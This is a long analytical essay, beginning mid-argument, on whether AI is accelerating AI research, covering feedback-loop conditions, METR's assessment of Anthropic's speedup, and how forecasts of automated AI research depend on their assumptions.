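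Mathematicians had also stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely more than 160 years earlier, so nobody had to think of the question. The critics often use "insight" to mean seeing which question to ask. Proving an existing conjecture can't test that ability, but producing a new definition or theory that mathematicians found fruitful would.

A list of solved problems isn't enough to calculate an elasticity. A researcher would also need the compute spent on each problem, including unsolved ones, and failures seldom make the news. A problem's fame is a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine.

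### Observations that could decide the matter

A long period without a breakthrough would count against the input-driven view, but how strongly depends on the assumed rate. In the earlier example, with a 5% rate and effort tripling every year, the chance of five years passing without a breakthrough is about 1 in 60,000. With a 0.5% rate, it is 1 in 3. Forecasters who want to learn from such a period therefore have to name the breakthrough and its rate in advance, because otherwise they can always say afterward that the idea was hard.

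The growth of A would be a more informative test than revenue, which would be misleading because, according to Sutskever, companies following the current approach could earn enormous sums even if it stalls. If A's growth slowed at every leading company at once while research effort kept growing, and stayed slow after they had tried other directions, that would favor the critics. A slowdown that ended when the companies moved money to new methods would favor the input-driven view.

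Suppose the next large advance comes from a small group with a few chips, which finds a method that no large company was pursuing and overtakes the frontier within months. That would support Byrnes and would suggest that the weight on experiment compute, γ, is close to zero for the most important research. It would be weaker evidence that effort is irrelevant, because hundreds of other small groups might have been looking too. To test whether effort matters, we would need to know how many people had tried similar ideas, including those who failed.

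Funders could test directly whether spending brings conceptual advances sooner. They could choose a set of neglected approaches, increase support for a random half, and count how many methods from each half companies use ten years later. If the better-funded half produced no more of these methods than the other, it would be hard to argue that money speeds up conceptual advances. The results would come too late for anyone who needs a forecast now.

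A faster version of this test is possible in mathematics. Before a new AI system is ready, mathematicians could list open problems, and the developers could then run the system on all of them with different amounts of compute. On the input-driven view, the share solved should keep rising with compute. If that share levels off while compute grows a hundredfold, and a later system with one new idea solves the rest using little compute, the critics will have a good example of the kind of conceptual idea they mean.

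## What happens when AI itself supplies the research labor?

Past growth figures are a poor guide to how much each research input contributes. AI assistance could provide a better test because it can add a great deal of research labor within months. If hiring and chip purchases continue at their old rates and someone measures the extra labor, a forecaster could use the production function to predict how much faster algorithms should improve, then compare that prediction with the actual improvement.

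A company has to recruit human researchers from outside, but improving its own algorithms gives it better AI researchers, which can then find still better algorithms.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress after a company stopped adding people and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. With only human researchers, it would require an idea-difficulty exponent φ above 1. With AI researchers the condition is

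r × ε × s > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and s is the number of ECI points a company gains when algorithmic efficiency A rises 2.7-fold. The new term, ε (epsilon), is the percentage increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and s at 6.5, so ε has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, a 1% rise in A adds 0.065 ECI points, which raises research effort by 1%. Because r is 1, this just offsets the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

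Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 gives 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

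ε is by far the weakest number in the calculation, and they say they have "almost no evidence" for it. An average over 16 points could hide a recent jump. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 19%. On the other hand, the survey asked about people's productivity, while research effort also includes experiment compute. If labor has an exponent of 0.55, fourfold labor raises effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

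A second way to estimate ε treats a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older research on trading training compute for running compute implies that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues get ε by multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, which no company publishes. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half the research budget at 30%, or slightly more than the entire budget at 15%.

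The threshold also depends on r. If A grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. We therefore can't tell from this calculation whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

A loop that passes the test today might not pass it for long. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that part's compute a thousandfold, total compute falls by only about half, so A only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this because AI systems are better at some parts of the work than others. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing code, from the broader ones that matter in most jobs. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate even if the rest of the economy doesn't.

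### Measuring the extra labor

Surveys are the most common source of estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but the answers depend heavily on the question. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed both the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was threefold for speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold for value. The gap may arise because people spend the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

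People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reports. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it gave the company's internal survey little weight, citing the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

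In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that Anthropic never explained what its staff meant by a fourfold productivity gain. They could have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI was as useful as having four times the staff, or that it was as useful as having everyone think, write and hold meetings at four times the speed. Greenblatt calls the last of these serial labor acceleration, and guesses that it was actually about 1.55 times. He considers speeding everyone up much more valuable than enlarging the staff by the same factor, because colleagues have to coordinate and often duplicate each other's work.

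Lines of code are easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, worked out what this might imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, Cobb-Douglas gives

research output per person = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

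This figure barely changes if coding and other research work are moderate complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding more than eightfold to produce so much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. They can't be perfect complements, because code output could then have at most doubled.

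Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In the 2025 experiment, programmers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code, the gain per researcher falls to about twofold. Some of the new code is barely useful. Kwa's example is a tool his colleagues at METR built to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks. His central estimate of the gain per researcher is still about 2.5-fold.

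A more reliable method is to give people the same task but different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

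This is close to what we need to estimate ε, because it compares two levels of capability. At 15% per point, a 1.8-fold gain in research effort would correspond to a gap of about four ECI points between the models, or about two points if labor's exponent is 0.55. But this was a pilot with a single task, and making a script run faster suits AI unusually well because the result is easy to measure.

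### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt converts labor into the pace of algorithmic progress with a Cobb-Douglas function:

pace = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Quadrupling research labor with the same experiment compute would make algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. His own guess of a 1.55-fold increase in labor gives about 1.3 times. He is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labor, so quadrupling labor could make algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast.

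AI capabilities speed up less than algorithms do, because part of their growth comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of past progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. If algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast and training compute grows as before, capabilities improve about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which would require about 5.3 times as much labor.

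Anthropic's system card for Mythos gave a very different figure. It said that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training, that implies an exponent on labor of only about 0.25, just below his plausible range. The survey may have measured something other than serial labor acceleration.

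These conversions apply only at the moment labor rises, because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. With r at 1, keeping algorithmic progress at twice its old rate would require research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If experiment compute still triples every year, labor has to grow about 22-fold a year. Hiring might triple labor each year, and AI would have to multiply it by a further seven.

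### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcounts and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

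METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it.

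*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. One unusually large training run could produce such a jump without any change in research. But newer, unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that explanation less likely.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share is applied to the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

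Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI, so it matters whether the true figure is above or below 2. In August the company said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*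 (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Greenblatt's function shows how much labor each estimate of the acceleration would require if labor were the only cause:

| Growth in capabilities, relative to before | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, relative to before | Labor required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 times | 1.3-fold |
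| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.4-fold |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 4.7-fold |
| 2.9 times | 3.85 times | 12-fold |

The required labor varies ninefold across METR's range, so the assessment is a weak test of any particular exponent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation with equal exponents and finds that a doubling requires four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to perhaps ten times because Anthropic has been using up easy improvements faster, and notes that its staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

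Taken at face value, a twelvefold increase in labor and a 1.9-fold acceleration imply an exponent of about 0.34, almost the same as the labor weight of 0.33 that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's budget. The agreement is probably a coincidence. The true exponent is higher if staff exaggerate their gains or if easy ideas are running out. It is lower if experiment compute grew unusually fast, because some of the progress attributed here to labor would then be due to compute.

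### Did Anthropic also run more experiments?

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that we should expect such an increase. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas and code, each additional chip for testing those ideas becomes more valuable. If researchers become 2.35 times as productive, a company has reason to use 2.35 times as much experiment compute. In Greenblatt's function, the pace then also rises 2.35-fold because the exponents add to 1. That matches the 1.9-fold acceleration in capabilities but requires only half the labor gain listed in the table.

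Tadepalli uses the exponents to divide the credit, giving labor 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the total acceleration, and experiment compute the other 36%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since experiments are a separate use of chips. The division depends partly on how credit is defined. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the whole 80%, some of it indirectly. The distinction matters most for predicting what would happen if the company couldn't get more chips.

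Tadepalli's argument assumes that Anthropic can obtain additional compute at a constant cost. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists this among the weaknesses he acknowledges. Extra chips for research have to come from new purchases or from training and customers, so each may cost more than the last. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's direct share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research, but that would restore the 80% only if it had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

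Under Cobb-Douglas, a company with a fixed research budget wouldn't shift money from salaries to chips when its researchers became more productive, because the share of spending on each would stay the same. It would buy more compute only if faster progress were valuable enough to justify a larger budget, which Anthropic's rapidly growing spending makes plausible.

But growth in spending isn't enough to explain an acceleration, since the total that Josh You of Epoch AI estimated was already growing quickly before October 2025. Experiment compute could have contributed only if it rose above its earlier trend. The missing data is how the company split its compute between research, training and customers over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and how much of its research is done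 by AI. Allocation data going back to 2024 would directly test Tadepalli's explanation.

### More capable AI researchers, or more of them?

So far, AI labor has been a single quantity that multiplies human labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, divides it into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it can do on those tasks with a given stock of chips. The paper treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

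If AI can do half of all research tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited AI labor could raise research output only about sixfold before the human tasks limited it. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370-fold. But a company might have only enough chips to run AI researchers equivalent to its human staff. Total labor would then at most double, even if the AI could do every task.

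A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. The paper calculates a separate return for each, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency, which resembles r, at 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). To estimate the return for capability, he combines the rising length of tasks that AI can complete with the distribution of how long research tasks take people. This gives 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22).

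Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, so a company whose models can do more and more research tasks could still have too little AI labor to sustain an acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency progress is slowest, and in 85% of those in the fifth where it is fastest.

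This looks more favorable to acceleration than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues found against a 15% threshold, but the two calculations measure AI's usefulness differently. Cunningham and colleagues use reported productivity gains, while Tadepalli infers from task length which research tasks AI can take over. He also assumes that a given trend in capability keeps freeing people from the remaining tasks. If those tasks are hard because they require judgment rather than many hours, task length will overstate how soon AI can do them. His model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could stop an acceleration that it predicts.

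### Loops through revenue and chips

The calculations above hold a company's chips fixed, but better AI also brings in revenue that the company can spend on more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study such feedback loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a 2026 working paper. They treat the economy as a network in which progress in one area speeds up progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues adopt their method.

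Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth alone can sustain it together. Suppose 1% better algorithms speed up algorithmic progress by 0.6% and the addition of chips by 0.5%, while 1% more chips speed up the addition of chips by 0.6% and algorithmic progress by 0.5%. If the number of chips is fixed, the percentage growth rate of algorithms falls, because each 1% improvement speeds up progress by less than 1%. If algorithms and chips both grow by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for their growth rates to rise.

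An AI company can spend extra revenue on larger training runs, more experiments or more AI researchers. In the earlier calculation, the core loop has a strength of 9% × 6.5, or about 0.59. Suppose each ECI point also raises revenue by 3%, chip purchases rise in proportion, and compute has a weight of 0.67 in research. The loop through training compute then adds 0.20, and the one through research compute adds 0.13. The total is about 0.91, which is below the threshold of 1. It would reach 1 if each point raised revenue by nearly 4%.

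Nobody has a good estimate of that percentage. If a company's revenue tripled during the 16-point gain in capability, it grew about 7% per point, but some of that growth would have come from customers adopting models that already existed. AI companies' budgets also depend on expected revenue as well as current sales, because investors finance much of their spending.

Revenue growth alone can give a false impression of a feedback loop. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

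Turning money into computing power also takes time. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, but a data center needs land, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data center projects that companies canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one within AI research. A company's algorithms could therefore improve faster for a while, until it ran short of computing power for experiments and had to wait for new data centers before progress sped up again.

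## What do forecasts built on this model say, and how much rests on their assumptions?

Published forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have differed by decades, although most since 2023 use some version of the law of motion. They differ in which inputs they include, how they combine labor with compute, and whether they assume a rate of algorithmic progress or derive it from research effort.

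### Forecasts anchored to the human brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report took the trend in algorithmic progress as given, so its model has no research inputs. Cotra made several guesses about how much compute it would take to train an AI system with human abilities, mostly by comparison with the brain, and took a weighted average. The median date at which developers would have that much effective compute was around 2050.

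According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A tenfold error in the amount required would change the slower forecast by less than two years, so the growth rate mattered much more than the comparisons with the brain that attracted most of the criticism.

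On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra started from the rate Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no such target for human-level AI. The retrospective argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while progress on harder tasks was much faster. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

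Davidson's 2023 model and *GATE* kept the comparison with the brain but made algorithmic progress depend on research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes both as dividing research into many tasks, which AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows. The share of tasks AI can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments together determine research effort. A semi-endogenous equation then converts effort into better algorithms, which raise effective compute and let AI do more tasks.

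With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040, or 2043 according to the retrospective. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings, so its main prediction is still untested.

### A year of automated research

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts later, when AI can already do all AI research, and doesn't predict when that will happen. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. Chips stay fixed, and labor and compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function.

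Their main results depend on three numbers:

- AI researchers initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- The return to research labor is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates while it is above 1.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit, and the return to labor falls to zero as it approaches that limit.

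They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and compute combined. They attribute half of that gain to software, so software alone would have to advance by six years at its recent pace to provide three years of overall progress.

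The median return of 1.2 is adjusted from Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision, which is also the starting point in Eth and Davidson's paper. Davidson and Houlden double that 1.4 to 2.8 for gains in capability and raise it to 4 for post-training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute has stopped growing, to 1.7 because new hardware would no longer bring easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns may fall before full automation arrives. The two upward adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and neither is based on direct measurement. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

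### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its December 2025 model has separate stages for automating coding and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the original version, the group extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and guessed what length would be enough to replace a company's programmers. The model then uses human and AI labor, research taste and experiment compute to calculate how quickly algorithms improve.

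The new model initially gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the date for a superhuman programmer moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the change to a smaller effect from AI assistance before coding is fully automated. The old model had implicitly set the idea-difficulty exponent φ to 1, so doubling the pace of research permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. Including experiment compute added about a year, and slower expected growth in compute and staff added about another. Revised estimates of other parameters added the remaining year. Most of the five-year change therefore came from correcting the model, and little came from new evidence.

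The forecasters then moved their dates earlier in response to new evidence. The dates below are for an AI system so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Each date combines the model's results with the forecaster's judgment.

| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
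| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in its forecast mainly to coding agents improving faster than expected. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, could also set the requirement for automated coding from programmers' productivity gains or from AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the methods differ only in how they set that requirement, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in the rest of the model.

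The forecasters were also much less certain than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles in August were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. They used the same equations but chose different settings and adjusted differently for what the equations might miss.

Three months later, the model appeared to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers, a harder milestone than automated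 coding, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, chosen mainly to match one uncertain number. If AI caused 80% of a 1.3-fold acceleration, which wouldn't have surprised METR, its contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

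Forecasts that rely on task length also rest on disputed measurements. In January, Cotra expected AI to manage 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those from Google's.

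If real and benchmark task lengths both doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap between them, or about five doublings, would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, which would make the delay longer. Although the period is short, this result supports basing forecasts on measured gains in research productivity rather than on task length.

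The main forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Research inputs | Algorithmic progress | How labor and compute combine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | None | Assumed trend | Not modeled | Human-level AI around 2050 |
| Davidson (2023) | Human and AI labor, experiment compute | Produced by research | Through the share of tasks AI can do | 2040 or 2043; around 2030 with newer data |
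| *GATE* (2025) | Human and AI labor, experiment compute | Produced by research | Through the share of tasks AI can do | 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI labor, fixed experiment compute | Produced by research | Cobb-Douglas | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Human and AI labor, research taste, experiment compute | Produced by research | CES, as slight complements | Automated coding in late 2029 or early 2032 |

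### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* answers a narrower question, which is how much later AI would reach a given task length if companies added compute more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker start from the equation

growth of time horizon = h × (growth of T + r × growth of E)

where h is the percentage increase in task length from 1% more effective compute.

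They then assume that training compute T and experiment compute E both grow as fast as a company's total research and development compute. With their estimates of 0.45 for h and 0.95 for r, task length grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of task length. This is a simplification, because companies would have to choose how fast to grow each kind of compute. If a company let T grow at its old rate but froze E, the growth rate of task length would fall by 49%, almost as much as if the growth rates of both were halved.

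The researchers tested the equation by comparing models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains seemed to shrink slightly in the largest models. The researchers call the evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

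The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. For example, if the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that, a milestone four doublings away arrives four months late, and one ten doublings away arrives almost four years late.

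The delays also depend on compute's effect staying constant. If the slight flattening in the largest models is real and continues, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

With human researchers included, the loss from halving compute growth is about 45%, but that calculation is based on OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year and leaves out AI researchers. If AI made research labor grow much faster than that, the proportional loss would be smaller, though a chip shortage could also limit how many AI researchers the company could run.

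### Changing one assumption at a time

Davidson and Houlden's equations show how much a forecast can depend on substitution and on the returns to research. Let S be the quality of software, starting at 1. They count any improvement as a doubling of S if it is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers, and they assume that S has recently doubled every three months. Their median values correspond to

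pace = F^0.6 / S^0.25

where F is research effort and a pace of 1 is the recent rate. With 900 times the labor and fixed chips, the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights gives F = (900 × S)^0.5. The pace is therefore 7.7 × S^0.05. It starts near their median speedup of 8 and slowly rises, because better software adds research labor slightly faster than ideas get harder to find.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the limit on software, which would make every wait somewhat longer.

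| Assumptions | Initial pace | Time for one year of AI progress | Time for three years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median: return to labor 1.2, σ = 1 | 7.7 times | 2.7 months | 6 months |
| Return to labor 2.4 | 7.7 times | 2.0 months | 3 months |
| Return to labor 0.6 | 7.7 times | 5.7 months | 6 years |
| σ = 0.83 | 4.0 times | 10 months | 12 years |
| σ = 0.71 | 2.6 times | 19 months | 32 years |

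Lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 raises the time needed for three years' worth of AI progress from six months to 12 years. At that σ, research effort can never exceed 32 times its old level, so the pace of progress can never exceed 8 / S^0.25 times the recent rate. Three years' worth of progress takes 24 doublings of software, by which time S^0.25 is 64 and the pace is at most an eighth of that rate. No company would go 12 years without new chips, so in practice progress would soon depend on buying them. A σ of 0.83 is within the range Davidson himself considers most likely.

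The five versions differ much less over the first year of progress. In all five, automation speeds up research at first, though with σ at 0.71 the average pace over that year of progress is already below normal. Because every version starts with a speedup, a brief acceleration would be weak evidence that research will keep accelerating.

Substitution matters less in forecasts where compute keeps growing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. In the simplified model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterward. AI takes over a rising share of research tasks but never all of them, and people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Its median forecast for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032.

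Kwa uses Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) and argues that another value of σ would make little difference, because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. He didn't run the model with a different σ, and the choice might matter. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labor relative to compute raises effort tenfold under Cobb-Douglas but only sixfold if σ is 0.83.

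He did vary the returns to research, but raising 1 − φ to 0.9, near the top of his range, moves the median only to 2034. The rate at which capability gains turn into automated tasks matters about as much, while labor's share of research matters less because labor and compute are both growing quickly. In the original AI Futures Model, by contrast, changing the assumption about whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially can move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

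Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years, but AI had automated too little research before 2025 for that to be useful. The forecasts of how automation affects progress are therefore getting their first real test now, and the AI Futures Model's large underestimate in November is one of the first results.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have no separate term for data. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. That assumption would be too optimistic if automated researchers ran short of expert-written material. In December 2025, Lifland added about a year and a half to his model's median date, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model.

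The AI Futures Model also omits AI that designs better chips or helps to build them, which could make progress faster. AI Futures Project notes that companies may be unable to use AI's technical skill fully if its judgment and reliability improve more slowly. Since August, the project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict what will happen if governments intervene.

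The hardest omission to correct is the possibility that AI needs an idea no current research is looking for. In the law of motion, any increase in effort speeds up progress. But if all of that effort goes to improving existing methods, none goes toward the missing idea, even after a 900-fold increase. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model includes neither a radically new approach nor the possibility that current methods stop improving soon after AI automates research.

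Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find new approaches soon after they speed up research. This is plausible if companies assign some of them to unfashionable questions, since pursuing such questions would become much easier. It is less plausible if every copy has the same view of which ideas are promising, or if testing a new approach takes chips that the company would rather use for its next model.

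A forecaster can still allow for this possibility without knowing what the idea is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that human-level AI needs an idea nobody is looking for. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 should then drop to 40%. The new median is the date by which the original forecast gave 62.5%, and the probability can't rise above 80% until someone starts looking for the idea. In August, Brendan Halstead made roughly this kind of adjustment for things the AI Futures Model might have missed. He lowered its chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.
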